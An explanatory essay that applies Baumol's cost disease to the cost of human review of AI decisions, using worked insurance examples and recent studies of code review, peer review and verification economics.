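# Baumol's Cost Disease and the Cost of Human Review of AI Decisions

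## What Baumol's cost disease is

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency for work to become relatively more expensive when its productivity does not grow but the productivity of other work does. The American economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s, with theatres, orchestras and schools in mind. It is relevant to AI because when a machine makes a decision and a person checks it, the process combines both kinds of work.

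In an example with invented numbers, an insurer's AI system reads a claim for a broken window and proposes to pay it, and an employee spends six minutes checking the file before the insurer sends the money. The AI-side cost, which covers computing, software and everything else except the checking, is ten cents. The unit review cost is the reviewer's cost per hour times the hours spent reviewing one decision. At 40 dollars an hour, six minutes of review costs four dollars. Next year the AI-side cost may fall to five cents, but the employee will probably still need about six minutes and will probably expect higher pay.

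Human review means that a person checks an AI system's decision or output and can change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Productivity means output per hour of labour, so the employee's productivity is ten files an hour. An activity is progressive if its productivity keeps rising over the years, and stagnant if its productivity rises little or not at all. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) acknowledged that this is a matter of degree, since even a visiting lecturer gains from jet travel. But he argued that an activity's technology, rather than historical accident, determines whether it is progressive or stagnant.

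On this account, how far producers can cut the labour in a product depends on the role that labour plays. Someone buying an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. Baumol's example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players half an hour each, or two and a half hours of labour in total. Neither critics nor audience would welcome an attempt to perform it with less.

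Whether human review is stagnant depends on what the review is for, so the claim needs checking case by case. Baumol listed "a variety of inspection services" with police and hospitals among the city services that offer little scope for productivity growth, and reading a claim file looks a lot like inspection. But an insurer that only wants errors caught is like the person buying the air conditioner, who cares about the product and not the labor that went into it. If a better screen layout lets the employee catch the same errors in three minutes, the insurer has lost nothing. A claimant who wants a human being to have considered the case is closer to the concert audience, because the person's work is part of what the claimant wants.

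### The two-sector model

Baumol's model has two sectors, and it ignores every cost except labour. In sector 1 productivity is constant. In sector 2 it grows at a steady rate *r*. With L₁ and L₂ for the labour in each sector, *a* and *b* for constants and *t* for time, the outputs are:

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, because workers can move and a sector that underpaid them for long would lose them. Baumol also let the wage grow in step with productivity in sector 2, so that Wₜ = Weʳᵗ. Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output:

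C₁ = Weʳᵗ × L₁ / aL₁ = Weʳᵗ / a

C₂ = Weʳᵗ × L₂ / bL₂eʳᵗ = W / b

Proposition 1 states that the cost of a unit from the stagnant sector rises without limit, while unit cost in the progressive sector stays constant because pay and productivity grow at the same rate. Dividing the stagnant sector's unit cost by the progressive sector's gives C₁/C₂ = beʳᵗ/a. The wage cancels, so the relative cost rises at rate *r* regardless of the general level of pay, provided that both sectors pay the same.

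Suppose that the quintet's musicians and factory workers all earn 20 dollars an hour. A performance takes two and a half hours of labour and costs 50 dollars, while an air conditioner takes ten hours and costs 200. If factory productivity and everybody's pay grow at 2 per cent a year, both double after 35 years. The air conditioner then takes five hours of labour at 40 dollars an hour, so it still costs 200 dollars. The performance still takes two and a half hours, so its cost doubles to 100 dollars, even though the musicians play no worse than before and their pay has only kept up with everyone else's. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, a later book chapter, Baumol compared productivity over three hundred years. The number of watches a person can make in a year has risen more than a hundredfold, while the productivity of live violin playing has probably not even doubled,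 even counting the time musicians save by jet travel.

The argument depends on the two sectors sharing a wage. Costs in the stagnant sector would stop rising if its labour market were sealed off from the rest of the economy and its wages stayed constant, which Baumol calls "a most unlikely possibility". In the symbols above, C₁ would then stay at W/a. The paper also allows that pay in one activity can lag behind pay elsewhere, though not indefinitely unless the activity is disappearing. This qualification matters more for reviewers whose other work AI may be taking over than for the schools and theatres the paper discusses. The pay of translators, covered later, provides some evidence on it.

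Proposition 1 concerns only cost. The amount of the stagnant product people keep buying depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Proposition 2 is that the stagnant sector's output tends to decline, and may ultimately vanish, unless demand for it is highly inelastic, meaning that buyers hardly respond to price. Baumol illustrated this with an elasticity of one. Spending on the two products then stays in a fixed ratio, A, so relative output, Y₁/Y₂ = aA/beʳᵗ, shrinks towards zero.

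With an elasticity of exactly one and a fixed labour force, the division of workers between the sectors never changes, so sector 1's output stays constant and shrinks only relative to sector 2's. For its output to fall outright, the elasticity has to be greater than one. Human review can also shrink in relative terms while its volume stays the same. Review coverage is the percentage of decisions that a human reviews at all. If a firm keeps checking a thousand decisions a day while its AI system goes from making two thousand a day to two million, coverage drops from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent, even though the firm has dismissed no reviewers.

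Baumol's examples of activities that decline as their costs rise include stately homes, whose running costs deter even the wealthy, and handmade pottery and glass, which firms kept producing for prestige while making their money from mass production. He also warns that quality can suffer when professionals become too expensive and amateurs, who are highly imperfect substitutes in a variety of fields, take over some of their work.

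Proposition 3 covers the opposite case, in which the ratio of the two outputs stays constant, perhaps because a government subsidises the stagnant one or because buyers insist on having it. The stagnant sector then absorbs ever more of the labour force, L:

L₁ = L × Keʳᵗ / (1 + Keʳᵗ)

Here K is a constant that depends on the output ratio. If half of all workers start in the stagnant sector (K = 1) and *r* is 2 per cent, the sector employs two thirds of them after 35 years and 88 per cent after a century. As this continues, growth in the whole economy slows towards zero, which is Baumol's fourth proposition. The paper's examples are retailing and higher education. In higher education, families kept paying the larger fees because good jobs required a degree. The broad shift in employment since then is in line with the model. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023), services accounted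 for about 70 per cent of employees in the OECD countries in 2020, ten percentage points more than in 1995. But people may also want more services as they get richer, so the increase cannot be attributed to Baumol's mechanism alone.

Rising costs do not make stagnant services unaffordable. In the example above, a music lover on the common wage works two and a half hours to pay for the quintet both at the start and 35 years later, while the work needed to buy the air conditioner falls from ten hours to five. Baumol (2006) concluded in *The Arts in the "New Economy"* that a society whose productivity is growing can have more of everything if it chooses, and that only "a sort of money illusion" makes cutting back on the arts, health care or education look necessary. This seems right for a society, but an insurer deciding what to do about its claims department compares spending the four dollars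 there with whatever else it could do with them.

### Nordhaus's test on American industries

The 1967 paper gave illustrations but did not try to document them. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus used data on US industries from 1948 to 2001 to test statistically whether those with slower productivity growth also had faster-rising prices, slower-growing output and different trends in employment.

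The price comparison matters most here because it bears on whether pay moves together across the economy. If it does, an industry whose productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than another's should see its prices rise about one point a year faster. If workers in the fast-improving industries instead kept the gains as higher pay, prices in the two would hardly diverge. Nordhaus found a pattern very close to the first, in which each extra point of productivity growth came with almost a full point less growth in prices. Over the 53 years of the data, a gap of one point a year makes the slower industry's product about 70 per cent more expensive relative to the other's.

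Output followed Proposition 2, at least in relative terms. When one industry's productivity grew a percentage point a year faster than another's, its real output grew about three quarters of a point faster on average. The slower industry's relative price rose by more than its relative output fell, so spending on its product grew roughly a quarter of a point a year faster. Nordhaus also found that hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in progressive industries outside manufacturing, and that the rising share of stagnant sectors lowered overall productivity growth.

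This is good evidence for the mechanism across whole industries over decades, but weaker evidence about any one occupation over five years, which is closer to what a forecast about AI reviewers needs. Measurement error alone can also push the data towards the pattern Baumol predicted. If statisticians miss an improvement in the quality of schooling, for example, they overstate its price growth and understate its productivity growth by the same amount. The result is therefore most convincing for industries whose output is easy to count.

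### Activities that mix the two

The insurance claim is a single product with a progressive part and a stagnant part, so it doesn't fit wholly into either of Baumol's sectors. The closest precedent is a later extension of the theory, *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, in which Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) called such activities asymptotically stagnant. These activities combine an input that keeps getting cheaper with labour that does not, in more or less fixed proportions. At first the cheapening input makes up most of the cost, so the whole activity gets cheaper fast. As that input's price falls, there is less left to save on it. Eventually nearly all of the cost is labour, and the cost of the activity rises as a string quartet's does.

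Their example was computing. Hardware prices were falling fast, but people still had to write the software and maintain the machines. Baumol repeated an estimate in the later chapter that this "handicraft" part rose from perhaps 20 per cent of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s to about 80 per cent by the end of the decade.

The figures of 20 and 80 per cent are rough estimates, and Baumol introduced them as such. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact percentages. In other figures from the period, the change comes much earlier. *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, points out that the best-known chart of software's rising share, published by the engineer Barry Boehm in 1973, was partly a forecast and concerned command and control systems built to order for the US Air Force. A curve fitted to Boehm's chart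 in *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023), on the same blog, has software at nearly 70 per cent of the budget by 1970. In the early 1980s Harvey Cragon and Werner Frank each published an article treating the ratio as a myth, although Frank had made an early forecast of it.

To see what a shift of that size would involve, suppose a computing job costs 100 dollars, 80 for hardware and 20 for labour. Suppose also that the hardware cost falls by a factor of 16 every ten years, while pay rises 2 per cent a year and the hours of labour stay the same.

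| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $80.00 | $5.00 | $0.31 |
| Labour | $20.00 | $24.38 | $29.72 |
| Total | $100.00 | $29.38 | $30.03 |
| Labour's share | 20% | 83% | 99% |

In the first decade, labour's share of the cost quadruples while the job becomes about 70 per cent cheaper. In the second decade, hardware improves at the same rate, but the total cost does not fall. Labour's share can therefore be large and rising whether the total cost is falling, flat or growing. The same is true of the review share, the percentage of a decision's total cost that goes to human review.

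In the second stage, computerised libraries did not become steadily cheaper to run than conventional ones. Baumol and Blackman (1983), in *Electronics, the cost disease, and the operation of libraries*, observed that many had expected them to, because hardware was getting so cheap. But software and other labour had come to make up most of the budget, so cheaper machines could no longer reduce the total much.

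Baumol expected users to respond by substituting. A factory can pay for computation to schedule its production and so need fewer machines, but if computation becomes too expensive relative to machines, it will schedule without it and buy more machines. The parallel with AI review weakens here, because the factory could not keep the computation and drop the programmers when the hardware was useless without software. The insurer's AI system can approve a claim whether or not anybody reads the file, so the insurer can drop the expensive human review and keep the AI system.

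## How review comes to dominate the cost, and when that creates pressure to cut it

Before the insurer drops its reviewers, it will want to know how much of its spending goes on them. If *a* is the AI-side cost of a decision, *w* the reviewer's cost per hour and *t* the hours that one review takes, then:

Review share = wt / (a + wt)

In Baumol's 1967 model, stagnant work becomes more expensive relative to other work because pay rises. With AI, review's share of the cost would rise even if pay stayed the same, because *a* is falling so quickly.

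### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insurer also uses AI for water-damage claims, which take more computing than broken-window claims. The system reads the policy, the photographs and the plumber's report and proposes a payment, at an AI-side cost of $3.00. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour then spends three minutes on the file, which adds $3.00. Each year the AI-side cost halves and the reviewer's pay rises by 3 per cent, but the review still takes three minutes.

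| Year | AI-side cost | Unit review cost | Total | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 | 50% |
| 1 | $1.50 | $3.09 | $4.59 | 67% |
| 2 | $0.75 | $3.18 | $3.93 | 81% |
| 3 | $0.38 | $3.28 | $3.65 | 90% |
| 4 | $0.19 | $3.38 | $3.56 | 95% |
| 5 | $0.09 | $3.48 | $3.57 | 97% |

(The totals are sums of unrounded figures.) Over five years, review rises from 50 to 97 per cent of the cost of a decision, while the total cost falls by 40 per cent. Nearly all of the saving comes in the first three years. By the fifth year, so little AI-side cost remains that the increase in reviewers' pay exceeds any further saving, and the total rises by a cent.

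Rising pay contributes very little to the change in review's share of the cost. If pay stayed flat at $60 an hour, the share would still reach 97 per cent. If pay rose but the AI-side cost stayed at $3.00, the share would reach only 54 per cent. This is because cheaper AI doubles the ratio of review cost to AI-side cost, *wt/a*, every year, while higher pay multiplies it by only 1.03. The ratio starts at 1 and reaches 37 after five years, compared with 32 without the pay rises. A later section considers whether reviewers' pay really keeps up with the wider economy, which affects the size of the review bill but hardly changes the share.

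Faster reviewing does not change review's share of the cost much either. If better software halved the review time to 90 seconds, the share after five years would be 95 per cent instead of 97. To bring it back to 50 per cent, the reviewer would have to finish each file in about five seconds. A high share therefore does not by itself show that reviewing is wasteful.

### How fast the AI-side cost is falling

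The yearly halving is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely depending on which price is measured. The most recent estimate comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which uses prices and usage from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Holding capability, speed and a few other features fixed, Zhang and colleagues found that the price per token fell by 71 per cent a year, halving in under seven months. The average price that buyers paid fell by only 17 per cent a year, because they kept moving to better models and so took much of the gain as capability rather than savings.

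In the worked example, if the AI-side cost fell by 71 per cent a year, it would be below one cent after five years, and review would make up 99.8 per cent of the total cost. If it fell by only 17 per cent a year, it would still be $1.18 after five years, and review would make up 75 per cent. The example's assumed halving each year lies between these two rates.

An insurer also has to switch models to get the lower price. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of models already on sale rarely changed, and that new models accounted for the decline. An insurer that keeps the model it has tested on its own claims may save very little, and one that switches has to test again.

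In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the cost of finished work. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed to complete a standard test by the price per token, so a model that reasons at greater length counts as more expensive. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold (a little less than half) for the lowest. A routine claim probably needs a far less capable model than the best available, so the slower rate may be the better guide to its cost.

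The price per token also fell sharply for business customers in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that firms using Ramp, a platform for managing corporate spending, paid 48 per cent less per token in October than in late February. Part of the drop came from a change in what firms bought. Long sessions with AI agents reuse a lot of stored text, for which AI companies charge less. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported from the same platform that customers were also switching to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of total usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September.

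Switching to a cheaper model can make review more necessary. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 tests, mostly of professional and agentic work, but on a test of recalling details from very long documents it scored 41 per cent against GPT-5.5's 82. An insurer with long claim files could save 80 per cent on tokens by switching to Luna, but the system could miss more of the details in those files.

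The AI-side cost may also not be falling. Even if tokens get cheaper, a decision can cost more if the AI uses more of them, and agents that plan, call other software and check their own work use a great many. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the longer output every time. Gundlach and colleagues found support for this in their data, where the cost of running the most capable models of the day rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

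*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues in reply that these costs do not last, because the price of any given capability soon falls. In April 2025, for example, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million to do the same, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost had fallen by a factor of three. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. This is much more cautious than its earlier estimate, which ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task and did not account for models that reason at length. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in use.

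Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply are compatible, because Ord is concerned with the hardest work AI can do at any given time, while the falling prices are for work that stays the same. A water-damage claim is the same work from year to year, provided the insurer is content with its current accuracy. If the insurer always bought the most capable system and its AI-side cost tripled in a year to $9.00, the review share would drop to 26 per cent. The share would also stop climbing if the price per token fell by 17 per cent a year while each decision used 20 per cent more tokens, because the AI-side cost would stay close to $3.00.

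Some AI-side costs are unrelated to tokens. If 50 cents of the original $3.00 paid for software licences that never got cheaper, the review share would be 86 per cent after five years. So 97 per cent is plausible for a routine decision with few such costs, but too high for many other decisions.

### Pressure on the budget

Suppose the insurer decides 100,000 water-damage claims a year and reviews them all. Over the five years, its annual review bill rises 16 per cent, from $300,000 to about $348,000. Its annual AI bill falls from $300,000 to about $9,000, so the total falls from $600,000 to about $357,000. If the insurer's premium income also grows by 3 per cent a year, review takes the same share of that income as before.

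At fixed volume, the insurer spends less in total than it used to, so review's large share of the cost does not itself create a need for savings. If the insurer needs savings for another reason, there is reason to expect cuts to review, because it is almost the only item left to cut.

If the number of claims triples, the insurer needs 15,000 hours of review a year instead of 5,000, and the review bill rises to $1.04 million, about three and a half times what it was. Total spending rises by 79 per cent even though the AI has become nearly free. If the extra claims come from having three times as many customers, premiums triple too and can pay for more reviewers. The budget comes under strain when the number of decisions grows faster than income, for example because existing customers make more claims or because the insurer starts using AI for decisions it has never charged for.

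### Pressure from rivals that skip review

A competitor that does not review its AI system's decisions initially pays $3.00 per decision, while the insurer pays $6.00. After five years, the competitor pays nine cents and the insurer $3.57, so the competitor's cost is about one thirty-eighth of the insurer's. The gap widens even if neither company makes more decisions, so in this case it might be enough on its own to put pressure on the insurer to cut review.

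The pressure to cut review depends on what the customer is buying. Suppose a household policy costs $1,200 a year and one policyholder in twenty claims for water damage. Review then costs the insurer about 17 cents per policy, so a rival that skips it can charge that much less. Few customers would change insurer to save 17 cents. Now suppose a specialist company sells claim assessments to small insurers, one file at a time. A rival that skips review can offer something that looks much the same for nine cents instead of $3.57, and a small insurer with thousands of files will be tempted to switch.

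In dollars, the saving from dropping review has grown only from $3.00 to $3.48. The specialist's rival could already charge half as much in the first year, so the customers who stayed presumably wanted the review or had some reason to distrust an assessment without it. They still have those reasons when the AI gets cheaper, but staying now means accepting a much larger relative price difference. A legal minimum on review that bound both companies would remove that difference.

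### Pressure from decisions that never get made

An insurer that reviews every decision cannot make one for less than $3.48, however cheap the AI becomes. Suppose it could use AI to check photographs of customers' pipes every month and warn them of early leaks, and each check is worth 50 cents. The AI-side cost is nine cents, so the checks are worth making if nobody reviews them. If someone reviewed each one, the insurer would lose about three dollars per check, so it would not start making them.

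Review has not made anything less affordable here, since a reviewed decision cost $6.00 at the start and costs $3.57 now. The loss consists of decisions that the AI has made possible and the review rules out. Its size depends on how many people would want decisions at the lower price, which is to say on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price and customers pay what a decision costs, the volume without review is larger than the volume with review by this factor:

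((a + wt) / a)^ε

After five years that is about 38^ε. One can also add up the value of the lost decisions, counting for each what it is worth minus its AI-side cost. Per reviewed decision, with *p* for price, this comes to:

∫ [((a + wt) / p)^ε − 1] dp, from p = a to p = a + wt

| Price elasticity | Volume without review, as a multiple of volume with it: start | After 5 years | Value lost per reviewed decision: start | After 5 years |
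|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | $0.19 | $0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 6.2 | $0.51 | $2.51 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | $1.16 | $9.52 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 235 | $1.97 | $33.47 |

The lost value is much smaller than the $3.48 cost of each review if the elasticity is 0.2, but almost three times that cost if the elasticity is one. The pressure to cut review therefore depends heavily on how demand responds to price. These figures exclude the harm from errors in the extra decisions, and they depend on the elasticity holding over a 38-fold range of prices, which nobody has observed. For water-damage claims, the elasticity must be close to zero, because cheaper processing does not cause more pipes to burst.

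Evidence on the elasticity of demand for AI decisions is thin. In Ramp's data, according to Phillips, firms' token use kept rising in August and September 2026 while their spending on tokens stayed flat. If lower prices were the only cause, that would imply an elasticity of about one. But two months is a short time, and firms may be using more tokens per decision without making more decisions. Zhang and colleagues recorded much larger growth on OpenRouter, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Average prices fell too slowly to explain much of that growth, so better models and new kinds of use must account for most of it.

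Even where demand is very elastic, the insurer can keep a reviewer on every water-damage claim and let the 50-cent pipe checks run without one. The share of decisions reviewed would then fall sharply, but spending on review would not change. The insurer faces pressure to cut existing review only if it, or somebody with authority over it, insists on treating every decision alike.

### When review is worth its cost

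None of the three pressures settles whether the insurer ought to cut review. For that it has to compare what a review costs with the loss it prevents. Let *e* be the chance that the AI system's decision is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, and *H* the loss from an error that gets through. Review pays if:

e × d × H > wt

Suppose that 4 per cent of the proposed payments are wrong, that reviewers catch half of these and that each uncaught error costs $300. A review then prevents an average loss of $6.00, so it is still worth having after its cost rises from $3.00 to $3.48. The loss a review must prevent to be worthwhile has risen by 16 per cent, but if the cost of errors also rises by 3 per cent a year, as it might when repair bills rise, the benefit of review rises as fast as its cost. The AI-side cost is not part of this comparison, so the insurer has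 no new reason to stop checking an AI system that becomes 32 times cheaper without becoming more accurate.

Greater accuracy gives the insurer a reason to cut review. If the error rate fell to 2 per cent, a review would prevent a loss of only $3.00 and would no longer cover its cost. The catch rate may fall too. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can check, notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the errors. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the remaining errors, each review would prevent a loss of $1.50.

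Cheap AI can also change the result by offering a substitute for the reviewer. At the start, having a second AI system check the first would have cost $3.00, the same as human review. After five years it costs nine cents. If the second system removes half of the errors before the file reaches the reviewer, human review prevents only $3.00 of loss, less than its cost of $3.48. But two similar systems may well make the same mistakes. If the second system removes only a quarter of the errors, human review still prevents $4.50 of loss and is worth its cost. Much of the case for keeping human reviewers therefore depends on how different their mistakes are from the AI's.

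### Why a firm might skip review that is worth having

The break-even test includes the whole loss from an error, whoever suffers it, but a firm may count only its own part. This difference is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which argues that deploying AI systems without verification becomes "privately rational" for firms even though it harms everyone else.

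Their model has a range of tasks, *i*, ordered from the easiest to automate (0) to the hardest (1). In the simplified version, each task has two costs:

Cost to automate: c_A = i / K

Cost to verify: c_H = w × f / S

Here *K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, *w* for the wage, *S* for the reviewer's experience and *f* for the time it takes before anyone can tell whether the result was right. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues count all of this time, not just the minutes spent inspecting, because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. A more experienced reviewer can judge sooner, so a higher *S* lowers the cost.

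A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage. It can afford to verify the result if the cost of human verification, c_H, is below *B*, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that pass both tests are in the "safe industrial zone", and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "runaway risk zone". The "measurability gap" is the proportion of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the proportion that people can affordably verify.

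Suppose, to put numbers on it, that people can affordably verify half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard. If AI can cheaply do 30 per cent of tasks, 15 per cent of all tasks are automated and unverifiable. If computing power grows until AI can do every task, the figure is 50 per cent. The measurability gap goes from minus 20 to plus 50 percentage points. (It starts below zero because people can verify many tasks that AI cannot yet do, so a negative gap does not mean that everything automated gets checked.)

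In this model, cheaper AI widens the gap by bringing new tasks within its reach, but it has no effect on tasks that the firm already automates and verifies. In the insurance example, review prevents $6.00 of loss per claim. An insurer that bears the full loss has a verification budget of $6.00 and still reviews claims after five years. An insurer that bears 40 per cent of the loss, with policyholders bearing the rest, has a budget of $2.40 and would have skipped review from the beginning, when the AI-side cost was still $3.00. Only an insurer that bears between 50 and 58 per cent of the loss would review at first and then stop as pay rose. For decisions that are already automated, then, the conclusion of Catalini and colleagues depends much more on weak liability than on the cost gap.

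Liability plays a large part in the argument. A firm that verifies its AI systems also produces tools and knowledge that others can use, so it captures only some of the benefit. Where buyers cannot tell careful work from careless work, cheaper careless work drives out the rest. The specialist company selling claim assessments is in this situation. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise *B*, which in the model directly enlarges the set of tasks that firms verify.

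In the model, review can also fail without weak liability or growth in volume. People learn to review by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. As experience declines, *S* falls and verification costs more. If less experienced reviewers needed six minutes per claim instead of three, each review would cost $6.96 after five years, and even an insurer that bore the whole loss would stop reviewing. This is a plausible worry about the next decade or two. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure bears on how many people are getting the training, but it does not yet show that reviewers are becoming slower or worse.

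They also describe a "verification cost disease", which occurs if experts' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does. An expert with four times the experience might need a quarter of the time but charge eight times as much per hour, so each verification would cost twice as much. Unlike Baumol's cost disease, this results from the scarcity of experts and doesn't depend on productivity in other industries.

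The paper's MIT Sloan press release, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The model is less rigid, since better monitoring tools reduce *f* and practice on simulated cases raises *S*. But it takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so it shows the direction of each one's effect and not how soon verification would fail.

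### When volume outruns the reviewers

Other papers from 2026 are concerned with the sheer number of items to review. Naito considers patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone may submit material and a named person or organisation is accountable for checking it. Proper review is possible only while:

V × L ≤ C

*V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. At three minutes each, the insurer's 100,000 claims take 5,000 hours to review. If it has 6,250 hours of reviewer time and adds none, while claims grow by about 25 per cent a year, tripling in five years, the reviewers will fall behind after about a year. Doubling their hours would delay this by a little over three years.

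Naito proves a general version of this. If the load grows by a constant percentage while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. When the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity delays that moment by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent delays it by only 11.4 years.

The proof depends on capacity growing by a constant amount. If capacity also compounds, Naito shows, the load overtakes it only if the load grows faster. An insurer whose premiums grow along with its claims can keep hiring, so money sets its limit. A patent office that needs years to train an examiner is more at risk of falling behind. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to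 AI-assisted drafting. One month could be an outlier, and Naito presents the capacity constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet fitted to data.

When there are more decisions to review than reviewers can handle, they may spend less time on each one. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. An organisation under pressure can therefore cut review by reducing *t*, the time spent on each review, while still reviewing 100 per cent of decisions and keeping every reviewer employed.

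*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific publishing. Peer review works as a filter only while the cost of checking a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the research community can manage. Ma attributes the growth in that number to AI. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and expertise to deter many weak submissions, and AI has removed most of that effort. In a system where anyone can submit, the cost gap and the growth in volume are therefore compatible explanations, because lower production costs bring in the extra papers.

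The insurer's position is different because the number of burst pipes largely determines how many claims it gets, though AI might still make it easier for customers to file doubtful claims or to appeal. Naito makes a similar distinction, exempting AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of patients determines the volume of diagnoses.

Ma wants researchers to publish a structured map of their claims and evidence next to each paper, so that checking takes less time. Naito would instead cap the amount of material that enters review, reasoning that a one-off reduction in checking time delays the problem by only a few years if submissions keep compounding. The arithmetic seems right, but a few years may matter a good deal to a journal, and a cap turns away sound work along with the rest.

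### Whether a richer society can pay for it

Baumol answered worries about rising costs by arguing that a society with growing productivity can afford its stagnant services. In the worked example, this holds for a single decision. Assuming for simplicity that the reviewer's pay equals *w*, a reviewed decision at the start costs as much as the reviewer earns in six minutes. After five years, it costs as much as the reviewer earns in just over three minutes. Anyone whose pay has kept pace with the reviewer's can then buy the same reviewed decision with about half the work.

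The gains from cheap AI are spread over the whole economy, so they don't help a company that is losing customers to a cheaper rival. The specialist with the $3.57 assessment cannot use them to match a price of nine cents. Its customers could afford to keep paying for review, but each may prefer not to. Review will survive in such a market only if somebody requires it or buyers can see what they are getting for the money.

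The answer also works less well when volume grows. If a person must review every AI decision, the amount of review grows with the number of decisions, whereas Baumol's concerts and school lessons do not multiply because factories become more productive. As in Baumol's third proposition, reviewing then absorbs more and more labour. With an elasticity of one, the insurer in the example could make 3.8 million decisions a year without review for every 100,000 it makes with review. Reviewing all 3.8 million would take 190,000 hours a year instead of 5,000. Rising pay would not make those hours easier to afford, because the reviewers' pay would be rising too.

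## Software: a company that doubled its output of code

The number of burst pipes limits how many claims an insurer has to decide, but nothing similar limits how much code a software company can write. Software is therefore an example of what happens to human review when the volume of work grows quickly. A developer submits changes to a program as a pull request. In code review, other developers read the changes, ask for revisions if necessary and decide whether to merge them into the main version.

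The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized company that sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, so by the end reviewers were mostly checking code written by AI rather than by their colleagues.

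### How the company reached its target

Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. This helps separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company, which a simple comparison before and after June 2025 would not do. The method assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other developers' output. Adopters' output had not grown faster than theirs in the months before they started, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

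The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 12 per cent to starting to use AI, and about 46 per cent to starting and then continuing to use it. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, and the data cannot show which. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

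### What happened to review

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Dividing 3.1 by the 2.09-fold rise in output per developer suggests that the number of developers submitting code also grew about 1.5 times. If so, the number of reviewers kept pace with the number of developers, and the load on each reviewer rose only because each developer produced more.

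Review coverage fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table applies these percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310, assuming that the percentages and volumes refer to the same dates.

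| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
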